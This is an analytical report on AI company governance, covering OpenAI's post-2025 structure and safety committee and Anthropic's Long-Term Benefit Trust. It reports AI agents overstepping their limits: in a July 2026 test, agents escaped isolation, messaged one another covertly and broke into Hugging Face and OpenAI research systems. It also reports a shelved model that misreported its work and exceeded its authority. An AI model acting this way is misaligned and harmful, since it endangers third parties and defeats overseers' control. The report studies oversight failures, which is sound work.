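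The Foundation must give Bonta's office at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of these changes:

- a change of control of the company;
- a change to the company's mission;
- a charter amendment that ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces the rights of the Class N stock;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

The notice period begins only when the notice is complete, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review it. The memorandum gives him time to object or go to court, but not a veto. OpenAI does not have to give notice before releasing a model. His office may hear about a dangerous one in its regular meetings with OpenAI. It meets the company's senior staff at least quarterly and members of a Foundation committee twice a year.

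Only California's attorney general and OpenAI are parties to the memorandum, and the Superior Court in San Francisco hears disputes under it. A member of the public who thinks OpenAI has broken the memorandum can complain to Bonta's office but cannot enforce it. Both attorneys general also keep their usual power over charities. In Delaware, Jennings legally represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

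### A profitable but risky model

Suppose OpenAI has a model that its managers expect to earn $5 billion in its first year. The model passes every threshold in the company's safety rules, but some of the researchers who tested it think it could help criminals break into hospital networks. Releasing it would almost certainly count as a safety and security issue, because the SSC's authority expressly covers deployment.

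| Who decides | What they decide | Their duty | Who could challenge them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's board | Whether to release the model | To the mission alone | Stockholders with a large enough stake, in court or through the removal vote |
| The SSC | Whether to approve the release, require safeguards or halt it | To the mission alone | The attorneys general |
| The Foundation's board | Whether to replace the company's directors | To the mission alone | The attorneys general |

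If the SSC halts the release, investors lose the $5 billion and can do little about it. The certificate protects the company's directors from liability for complying, and investors have no vote on who sits on the Foundation's board. They could argue that the issue was not about safety, which would force a court to decide what the undefined phrase means. They could also try to remove company directors who supported the halt.

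If the SSC allows the release, the hospitals and patients it puts at risk cannot sue to enforce the mission. Stockholders might be able to, but until the company is listed they would need to hold 2% of it, worth about $17 billion at the March 2026 valuation, and they would be suing to stop something that makes them money. The remaining possible plaintiffs are the attorneys general, who could argue that the Foundation's directors allowed the release of a dangerous product for commercial reasons.

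The directors could reasonably reply that a useful model benefits humanity, and that its revenue pays for safety research and charitable grants. Taylor (2025) similarly says in *Built to benefit everyone* that the more the company succeeds, the more the Foundation's shares are worth and the more it can spend on philanthropy. The mission-only rule stops directors from considering stockholders' financial interests, but it is much less clear that it stops them from considering money that will serve the mission. An attorney general would need evidence of what the directors weighed, which is why Not For Private Gain calls for the SSC to record its reasons at the time of each important decision.

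### Did the charity keep control?

OpenAI responds that the nonprofit "remains in control" and now has the money to pursue its mission directly, beginning with a $25 billion commitment to health and to protecting society against the risks of AI. Jennings makes the stronger argument that the original plan would have removed the nonprofit from oversight of the business, whereas the final one makes safety the priority and keeps the SSC outside the company's control. Bonta, the California Attorney General, likewise said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions would put safety first and keep charitable assets for their intended purpose.

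Fried and Reiter support this, although they regard a board that can override investors as a risk. They take no view on whether society is better off with such a board at OpenAI. They find the new structure very similar to the old one because the same self-appointed directors are in charge and the law still lets them sacrifice profit.

Not For Private Gain accepts that the result is a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan, but calls it a significant downgrade from the control the nonprofit had before. Under the old structure, the nonprofit managed the whole business and the mission came first in every decision. Now the mission has priority only on safety and security, and the nonprofit has lost its right to govern AGI once OpenAI develops it. The campaigners also fear that the warrant rewards speed, because it pays out only if the share price rises more than tenfold. Public Citizen,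 a consumer advocacy group, went further in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, arguing that OpenAI had been operating as a for-profit company since at least November 2023 and urging the attorneys general to reject the plan.

Fried and Reiter discuss what the directors may do, while Not For Private Gain covers what they must do, so their views conflict less than they seem to. The directors can still put the mission first in almost any decision, but they are now required to do so only on safety and security. This is a loss for a charity, because whether the mission comes first depends more on the character of its directors. However, the written terms give the attorneys general something more definite to enforce than the general duties of a nonprofit board.

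Musk's 2024 lawsuit could have tested whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping. He wanted Altman removed, the 2025 restructuring undone and damages of $150 billion, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*.

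On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a jury of nine took less than two hours to find that Elon Musk had sued too late (Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026)). The time limit was three years for the charitable trust claim and two for unjust enrichment. Musk had testified that he did not grasp the extent of OpenAI's transformation until 2023. The jury's finding was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed both claims. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reported that the claim against Microsoft failed for the same reason and that a separate antitrust claim remained unresolved. Musk said he would appeal.

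The verdict did not decide whether OpenAI had acted lawfully. Even a plaintiff who sued in time might have struggled to undo the restructuring, because the judge was deeply hesitant to reverse the work of public officials, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. In practice, the power to hold the Foundation to its mission lies with the two attorneys general, who had already agreed not to oppose the deal.

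## OpenAI's safety committee in its first year under the new structure

When OpenAI's restructuring closed in October 2025, its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had four members, all part-time directors. Zico Kolter, the chair, said that the agreements with the attorneys general largely confirmed powers the committee already had. Fortune (2025) reported that he declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Most of what the public has since learned about the committee comes from a trial and a security failure.

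### Two requested delays

Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models" (transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain, 2026). The committee also held models up many other times by asking for information or more data before its final review. Kolter said that nobody had pushed back.

The testimony is good evidence that the committee reviews at least some models before release and that the company waits when asked, but much weaker evidence of how the committee uses its power. The SSC dates from 2024, so both formal delays may have come before the restructuring. Kolter's words are consistent with either a two-day wait for a missing test result or a three-month wait over a dangerous capability. The company might not have pushed back because it respects the committee, or only because the requests have been easy to grant.

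OpenAI has not disclosed which models were delayed, which risks worried the committee or how long the delays lasted. Not For Private Gain has also asked whether the SSC reviewed the company's February 2026 contract with the Pentagon.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security weaknesses and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. About 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them joined the attack, largely to find answers to the test. Agents also broke into OpenAI's research systems.

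Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the date testing resumed comes from Not For Private Gain.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Began leaving one another messages on an internal service, then reached the internet | By late May, one team had seen both kinds of activity |
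| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the service | On-call staff traced an alert to the agents and decided the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Crashed the service through heavy use | The security team opened an incident, fixed known weaknesses and began a rebuild |
| 7–8 July | Restored their message board and internet access | Resumed the tests |
| 10–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
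| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Investigated an alert, stopped the tests, linked the agents to Hugging Face and told the public |

OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for the 5 July response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Yet one team had seen similar messages in late May, and the on-call staff had traced the June alert to such messages. The people who decided to resume testing therefore lacked information that colleagues had had for more than a month.

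The on-call staff have a partial defence, because OpenAI had asked these models to find and exploit weaknesses and a successful test would produce some suspicious activity. But the agents were also communicating with one another, although the test was designed to keep them isolated. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. It also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

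OpenAI says it connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, but accounts differ on how it found out. OpenAI says its own monitoring alerted it on 19 July and that it then notified Hugging Face. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it learned of the problem from Hugging Face. In both accounts, OpenAI found out after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July.

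### What the committee knew

The first public sign of the SSC's involvement came on 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) announced that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on new security controls and their effects. Three days later a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the SSC was overseeing the company's review. OpenAI also promised to take the completed review to the committee and to an internal safety group. Its August post about the findings does not mention the SSC.

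None of these statements gives the date the committee first heard of the problem. In September, Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. If the committee knew about the May or June warnings, it has to explain why testing continued. It seems more likely that the company failed to inform the committee, even though the committee oversees its safety. There is no direct evidence of this, but even the leaders handling the July incident did not have all the information.

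The SSC's best-known power, to halt a release, would have done little to prevent the break-in, because the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, played a smaller part. The committee would have needed a say over internal testing. Its remit covers model development, but its approval rights are still undisclosed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company had to ask the committee before it restarted the tests.

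OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The changes are sensible, and part-time directors could not make such decisions themselves. But OpenAI's post does not specify when a warning must reach the SSC. A rule requiring staff to tell Kolter within a day about any unauthorised internet access could have given him about six weeks' notice of the attack on Hugging Face.

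### Paused training and a shelved model

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had responded by pausing two weeks of training on models meant for release and putting its largest planned training run on hold. The company also stopped much of its work on Astra, its next family of models, until it could meet a stricter security standard. According to Not For Private Gain, the largest run restarted on 28 August. In a November essay, summarised in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI's leaders wrote that they had also paused training and evaluation of the company's most capable models in September, and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

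OpenAI was improvising part of its safety process. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets the rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, dates from April 2025, although OpenAI had said it would review the framework at least once a year. Not For Private Gain points out that the framework does not reflect the Safety and Security Committee's power to require safeguards or stop a release. OpenAI was also supposed to update the framework before any model reached a "critical" level of capability, but it treated Astra as potentially critical before making that update. In August it promised a revision.

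On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, writes that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond the tasks it was allowed to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything involving safety had a trade-off, and that the model had fallen short on staying within its authority and communicating honestly about its work.

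This is the clearest public case of OpenAI giving up a planned product for safety reasons. Outsiders can learn almost nothing about the SSC from it, because neither Jain's published remarks nor the press coverage describes a role for the committee. The SSC may have privately insisted on the decision, or management may have made it before the committee had anything to veto. The timing also makes it hard to generalise from this case. Two months after the break-in, with a state investigation open, releasing a model known to exceed its authority would have been unusually risky for the company as well as the public.

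### Members and staff

The OpenAI Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026. Not For Private Gain found that the Foundation had recruited people for grantmaking and general operations, but found no public evidence that anyone had been assigned to help the safety committee oversee the company. In September the Foundation still had no chief executive.

At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain describes this as a worrying sign of how OpenAI sees its nonprofit. This criticism is a little harsh, since Taylor was answering a question about staff for safety research, which the company carries out. The committee needs people with enough time and technical knowledge to read the company's results and notice what is missing, but it does not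 need its own research laboratory.

OpenAI agreed in 2025 to give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, under a contract that is also secret. The SSC may therefore get a good deal of help from company employees, but those employees normally answer to the managers whose decisions the committee reviews. The 2023 board had a similar problem with Altman.

OpenAI appointed three directors in 2026. David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, joined the boards of both the Foundation and the company on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. Both banks are significant OpenAI customers. According to Not For Private Gain, six of the Foundation's ten directors then had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

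Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the Foundation's board and the SSC on 9 September. He also attends the company's board as a non-voting observer, according to Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Very little of the SSC's work is public, so it is difficult to judge the committee by that standard.

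Christiano brings expertise the committee badly needed and is its second member without a seat on the company's board. The Foundation's full board has changed less. Nine of its eleven directors still also sit on the company's board, and they could outvote Kolter and Christiano on any decision reserved for the Foundation, including appointments to the company's board.

### Compliance with the 2025 terms

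Christiano's appointment met the one-year deadline for adding a second director who serves only the Foundation. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by campaigners who had written to Bonta in May, calls the appointment a last-minute move to do the bare minimum and suggests a public relations motive. OpenAI made the appointment about six weeks before the deadline, so it was hardly last-minute. The suspicion about motive is more reasonable, because OpenAI acted seven weeks after disclosing the break-in and had given both July appointees seats on both boards.

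Not For Private Gain's September report, by lawyers and advocates from Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, is more systematic. It checks 20 of the 2025 terms. The group rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed compliance on another eight, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It called none of the 20 a definite breach, but rated three "potentially noncompliant" and one partly met, and left three open.

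| 2025 term | Evidence by late 2026 | Not For Private Gain's rating in September |
|---|---|---|
| The SSC can require safeguards and halt releases | Kolter's testimony about delays | Compliant |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | The rule is in the company's certificate, but the break-in raised doubts about practice | Potentially noncompliant |
| The company gives the Foundation adequate staff and resources | No known oversight staff; the contract is secret | Potentially noncompliant |
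| Most company directors are independent | Altman is the only employee, but several directors have business ties to OpenAI | Potentially noncompliant |
| A second director serves only the Foundation | Christiano joined on 9 September | To be determined |
| The company publishes a report on its mission every year | None by early September | To be determined |

A legal breach of the mission-only rule is difficult to establish. The rule binds the company's directors, but on-call employees decided on 27 June to let the test continue. Unless the directors knew of the warnings and weighed them against profit, they may not have made any decision to which the rule applied. This is a serious weakness, because most safety decisions at a large company never reach its board.

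The annual report should have been the public's main source on these matters. The first was due around the end of October 2026, on Not For Private Gain's reading. It is not established whether OpenAI published it on time. The campaigners had asked for the report to cover how the SSC used its powers, what resources it had, and what the company had told it about safety incidents.

The *OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It also accuses the company of dismantling its safety teams and removing safety from its mission. Fortune (2026) compared the mission statements in OpenAI's filings over the years and found that the latest no longer mentions safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, told the magazine that this would make it hard to hold the boards accountable for safety. OpenAI still describes safety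 as part of its mission on its website, and Not For Private Gain found no change to the mission since the restructuring. The omission still matters because directors may consider only the mission on safety issues, and they have to infer from "benefits all of humanity" how much caution the mission requires.

The evidence on safety teams is firmer. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. The *OpenAI Report Card* dates this to just before the break-in, while OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) dates it to afterwards. If the OECD account is right, the team's closure cannot help explain the failure. Moving safety work between teams does not necessarily reduce it, but does make it harder for a part-time committee to know whom to ask.

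### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta, who had said that the 2025 terms would put safety first, sued both the Foundation and the company. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he said the break-in was the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

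The complaint accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and of misleading the public about how securely it tested them. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) highlights another allegation, that the company obstructed the state's investigation. Bonta's lawyers say it answered their subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted communications.

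OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, its spokesperson Drew Pusateri pointed to the company's technical report, an independent report it had commissioned and its stronger safeguards. He said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. Anthropic and Meta models also got into other organisations' systems during tests. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's case was worse, partly because the Anthropic and Meta incidents began with an outside vendor's configuration mistakes, whereas OpenAI's staff had seen early signs of the problem and failed to fix it properly.

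No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI concedes in its own account that staff missed warnings and that important monitoring was not running. Bonta will find it harder to prove that the company knew its safeguards were inadequate and that it put growth first. The complaint quotes a warning about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" and attributes it to "current and former employees." The quotation may be awkward for the defendants because it matches, word for word, a sentence in Christiano's statement on joining the Foundation's board.

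The claims rest on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which apply to ordinary companies, so Bonta did not need the 2025 memorandum to bring them. The regular meetings it guarantees him did not provide enough information. He had to use subpoenas and still says he lacks a full list of incidents. If the SSC also depends on OpenAI to volunteer bad news, it may be missing information too.

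By suing the Foundation, Bonta also holds the body charged with OpenAI's mission responsible for conduct it was supposed to prevent, although the complaint refers to the Foundation and the company together as "OpenAI". Any penalty the Foundation had to pay would come out of charitable funds. In a press release from the Economic Security Project, campaigners in the EyesOnOpenAI coalition had instead urged him to revisit the 2025 agreement before OpenAI listed its shares and to examine whether the Foundation's board was independent enough. A court order to improve testing could make another break-in less likely but leave the same nine people on both boards.

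## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, 2023 to 2026

No trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) sits on the company's board, whereas most of the people who run OpenAI's Foundation also direct the company it controls. The trustees also have less direct power than the Foundation, since they can act only through the directors they elect.

### How Anthropic designed the trust

Anthropic's seven founders, who had all worked at OpenAI, wrote an early version of the trust into their first investment documents in 2021. The present version dates from 2023. Anthropic planned for five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Its board chose the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees elect their own successors. Morley and colleagues explain that terms last one year so that the trustees frequently re-evaluate one another. The trustees must consult Anthropic's directors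 and chief executive before they appoint anyone. Quartz (2026) reports that the trustees are paid only for their time and service.

The trustees' power comes from Class T stock, which at first let them elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. The trust would gain its third seat eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total, or on 24 May 2027 if that came sooner. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reported that the company had passed its fundraising milestones by May 2024, and put the second seat in July 2024 and the third in November. The trust therefore gained the right to elect a majority two and a half years before the deadline. Stockholders elected the other two directors.

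Anthropic said it started gradually so that it could correct an experimental structure. It also said that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that outside checks matter more as the company's effects on society grow.

The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect a customer's confidential information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense.

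### From the trustees to management

An Anthropic spokesperson said in 2023 that the trust itself could not dismiss the chief executive or any other employee, even with a majority on the board (TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). The trust also has no vote on whether to release a model, whereas OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release. Anthropic expected its board to make the most important decisions and the trustees to focus on long-term issues, such as whether its leaders have a good incentive to test future models for catastrophic risks even when they would rather be first to market.

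If the trustees believed that management was about to release a dangerous model, they would have to persuade or replace the directors, who would then have to overrule or dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic has published no timetable for this process, so the times below are estimates based on ordinary company practice and the trust's record.

| Step | Fastest plausible time | Likely delays |
|---|---|---|
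| The trustees learn of the danger | A day, if a director or employee tells them | Up to three months, if they wait for a routine quarterly report |
| They press the sitting directors to act | Two or three days | The directors disagree |
| They remove those directors and elect others | A day, with replacements ready | Months to recruit; the trust filled its second seat ten months after gaining it |
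| The new directors study the evidence and vote | One to two weeks | The new directors do not know the company |
| Management carries out the decision | A day | Staff and investors resist, as they did at OpenAI in 2023 |

Stopping a release could take less than a week if the sitting directors agree with the trustees. If the trustees have to replace directors first, it would take two or three weeks at best and more probably several months, by which time the model would be on sale. The trust is therefore much better suited to choosing cautious directors than to stopping a particular release. The threat of removal may work faster than removal itself, because a director who wants to stay has a reason to listen to the trustees.

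During OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked Brian Israel, its general counsel, whether the same thing could happen there. He said it could not. One of his reasons, TIME reported, was that even directors elected by the trust owe duties to stockholders. His answer was too confident, because Delaware's safe harbour for directors of public benefit corporations also covers those the trust elects. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could see the same thing happening at Anthropic. Anthropic's directors have more reason than OpenAI's old board to consider investors, and some of their decisions need more than a simple majority, but neither makes it impossible for them to dismiss the chief executive.

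### The stockholders' override

Anthropic wanted a trust that nobody could easily undo, but thought such structures rarely came out right on the first try. It therefore included the override, a "failsafe" that needs no consent from the trustees. Morley and colleagues describe it as a safeguard for stockholders against the trustees' actions. Anthropic expected most changes to be made by agreement between the trustees and either the board or the stockholders. The supermajorities needed for an override would grow over time, because Anthropic expected to have less need to adjust the trust and more at stake.

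Anthropic did not say how large they were. In May 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices on his website AI Lab Watch, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the company had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Stockholders could apparently overrule or even abolish it, and Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, the contract that governs the trustees. He inferred that the details would make the company look bad, since he saw little other reason to withhold them. This inference is weak because private companies rarely publish agreements with their investors, even when the terms are flattering. But his main point was sound, because stockholders could override the trust much more easily with 51% of the votes than if they needed 90%.

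Stein-Perlman soon obtained the company's charter from the State of Delaware and published the figures in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Stockholders could approve a change in either of two ways. The founders, the Series A investors (who had bought in during the 2021 round) and the holders of other voting preferred stock could vote separately, with all three groups having to agree. Alternatively, the holders of all voting stock except the trust's shares could approve the change in a single vote.

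| Who votes | Share needed until November 2025 | Share needed from November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes: founders | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Separate votes: Series A investors | More than 50% | At least 50% |
| Separate votes: other voting preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Single vote: all voting stock | At least 75% | At least 85% |

Until November 2025, three simple majorities were enough, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's talk of large supermajorities. The Series A threshold fell from a majority to exactly half.

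The founders had a veto over the separate votes throughout. If all seven held equal amounts of stock, four of them had to agree before November 2025 and six afterwards. They could also block the single vote if they held more than 25% of all votes, or more than 15% under the later rule. Outside investors may therefore have been unable to override the trust without the founders' help. The founders could not override it without investors either, unless they held nearly all the votes.

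Amazon and Google, the company's largest backers at the time, owned no voting shares, Israel told TIME. Holders of the Series B stock, much of which the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had originally bought, had no vote either. This removed the most obvious threat to the trust, but it also let investors who owned a fairly small part of the company hold a large part of the vote. The certificate did not show who those investors were.

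At least 75% of the directors also had to approve any change to the trust's terms in the certificate. On a board of five that meant four votes, so once the trust had elected three directors, at least two of them would have to agree to weaken it. The trustees could also remove directors who seemed likely to agree. Such strong protection is difficult to reconcile with an override that is supposed to work against the trustees' wishes. Stein-Perlman suggested that Anthropic might have been describing the trust agreement, which could have an easier amendment procedure. Morley and colleagues write that all the main documents use "a single, harmonized set of processes" for amendments, which suggests otherwise. Outsiders could not settle the question without reading the agreement.

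### What the trust agreement left open

Stein-Perlman also worried that the company and long-standing stockholders might easily subvert the trust because they can enforce the trust agreement. He later reported that someone independent had told him this power was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules, though he had not verified this. He had also come to think the override thresholds were reasonable.

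According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic "combines its pursuit of profit" with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. If the trust agreement contains similar words, a stockholder could argue in court that trustees who blocked a lucrative product had broken the agreement. The trustees might well win, but the prospect of a lawsuit could still make them more cautious about using their power.

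It was also unclear how far Anthropic could shift votes from one holder to another. From July 2024 the certificate required the company to give the trust five calendar days to respond before selling or transferring stock that carried half or more of the votes. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a threshold of 2%, though he admitted he did not know how much that would burden the company. Transfers of far less than half the votes could decide an override vote, and five days is too short for the trustees to recruit new directors.

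Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who co-wrote the paper on Ben & Jerry's risk, thinks the override is the best part of the design. It is a "kill switch" that makes the arrangement workable, according to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Fried expects trustees to push the company in their preferred direction but to back off if investors strongly object, because they want to keep their positions. Stein-Perlman likewise feared that the mere threat of a stockholder vote could stop the trustees from acting.

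Fried and Stein-Perlman disagree mainly about who is more likely to be wrong when trustees and investors clash. Fried is thinking of OpenAI, where he believes the board's attempt to protect safety ended up harming it. Stein-Perlman thinks the trust exists to resist people with enormous sums at stake, so it fails if it gives way to them. Both may overestimate the investors' power under the original terms, because the founders could block at least one of the two forms of override, and perhaps the other as well.

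### Nine trustees in three years

| Trustee | Position when appointed | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | Still serving |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group | 2023 | April 2024 |
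| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a development charity | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | 2025 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist and former chair of the US Federal Reserve | July 2026 | Still serving |
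| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard physicist | October 2026 | Still serving |

The trust has not had its full five members since December 2023. Matheny resigned to avoid a conflict with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. The trust then had three members for the rest of 2024, and again in the first half of 2026 and from August to October 2026. When Bernanke became the fourth trustee in July, Anthropic said it planned to appoint a fifth, according to Asianet Newsable. Cuéllar left in August, so Stubbs filled one of two empty places (UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*).

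The vacancies concentrate power in the remaining trustees. If the trustees decide by simple majority, two people could at times have chosen most of the board of a company worth nearly $1 trillion.

The trustees' expertise has also changed. Anthropic originally wanted people who knew about AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and three of the first five ran charities. Since Christiano left, no trustee has specialized in AI safety research. The trust has instead added a foreign policy expert, a former judge, an economist and a physicist. Anthropic (2026) explained that advanced AI would affect global health, international security and society, and Shah said the trust needed people who understood competition between nations.

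This is a reasonable defence for a body whose main job is to choose directors. Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, has probably made more high-stakes decisions under pressure than any AI researcher. But the trustees also rely on their right to request information, so they need to know what to ask for. Stubbs has some relevant experience. He belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence, and has written about how hard it is to reproduce research done with AI. Christiano now sits on the board of OpenAI's Foundation.

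Cuéllar's departure raised a different problem, because he left after little more than six months as a trustee to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, reporting to its president, Daniela Amodei (Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*). Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced him as a trustee. Still, banning trustees from holding a financial stake does little to keep them independent if they can move straight into senior posts at the company. A waiting period of a year or two would address this with few drawbacks.

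One-year terms have a similar weakness, because they make it easy to replace not only a trustee who does the job badly but also one who annoys the others or the company. Anthropic announced that Bahl and Robinson had "concluded their terms" and gave no further reason, though both praised the company's leaders as they left.

### The directors they elected

According to Stein-Perlman, the trust was due to elect its first director in September 2023. It chose Jay Kreps, chief executive of the data company Confluent, who did not join the board until May 2024. The certificate contains no explanation for the delay. In May 2025 the trust added Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. Shah cited his leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society (TheWrap's *Reed Hastings Joins Anthropic Board of Directors*). Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis,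 followed in April 2026.

When Narasimhan joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority. The trust reached that majority within the original four-year limit, but 17 months after gaining the right to it. Shah and his colleagues had left some of their power unused while Anthropic grew into one of the world's most valuable companies.

The board then had seven members, so a majority required four trust appointees. Anthropic's announcements had identified only Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan as trust appointees. The fourth may have been Chris Liddell, a former White House official who joined in February 2026, though Anthropic did not say who had elected him. The other candidate is Daniela Amodei, a founder and the chief executive's sister. Her seat may have passed to the trust in November 2024, with the trustees leaving her in it. If so, the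 trust's majority depended on a senior executive who could hardly judge management independently, and the trustees would probably have had to replace her before the board could dismiss her brother.

Kreps left the board in May 2026. Until the trust fills his seat, its appointees hold at most three of the six occupied seats, even though the trust controls a majority of the board's seats.

None of the three known appointees is an AI safety specialist, but Narasimhan comes from an industry where companies must satisfy a regulator before selling a product, which is useful experience for an AI company. He and Liddell were the two members of the board's safety and risk committee in October 2026, according to KSL.

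### Anthropic's case for an experiment

In 2023 Anthropic called the trust's design a hypothesis and said it was not ready to offer the design as an example for others. Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor who advised on the early design, told TIME that "even the best designs in the world sometimes don't work", though he had great hopes for this one. If the trust is seen as an experiment, a careful company should expect the override, the gradual start and the changes of trustee while it learns.

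The argument justifies the override better than it justifies the vacancies. Anthropic had allowed for a slow start when it set the milestones, but the trust still fell behind them. A company that calls itself empirical should also produce results that others can examine. The public can see whom the trustees appointed but has little way to tell what they advised or whether they ever changed a decision. Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, a research group, thought Anthropic had done a good job and had a better structure than OpenAI. But he considered any such company structure "extremely illegitimate" as a way to govern human-level AI and wanted binding government rules.

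Fried told Gioino in June 2026 that the trust was still untested, and that others might copy it if it worked for 10 or 15 years. Anthropic changed the conditions under which the trust would be tested four months later, when its October prospectus gave the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters outside the trust's control.

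## Anthropic's share classes for its stock market listing

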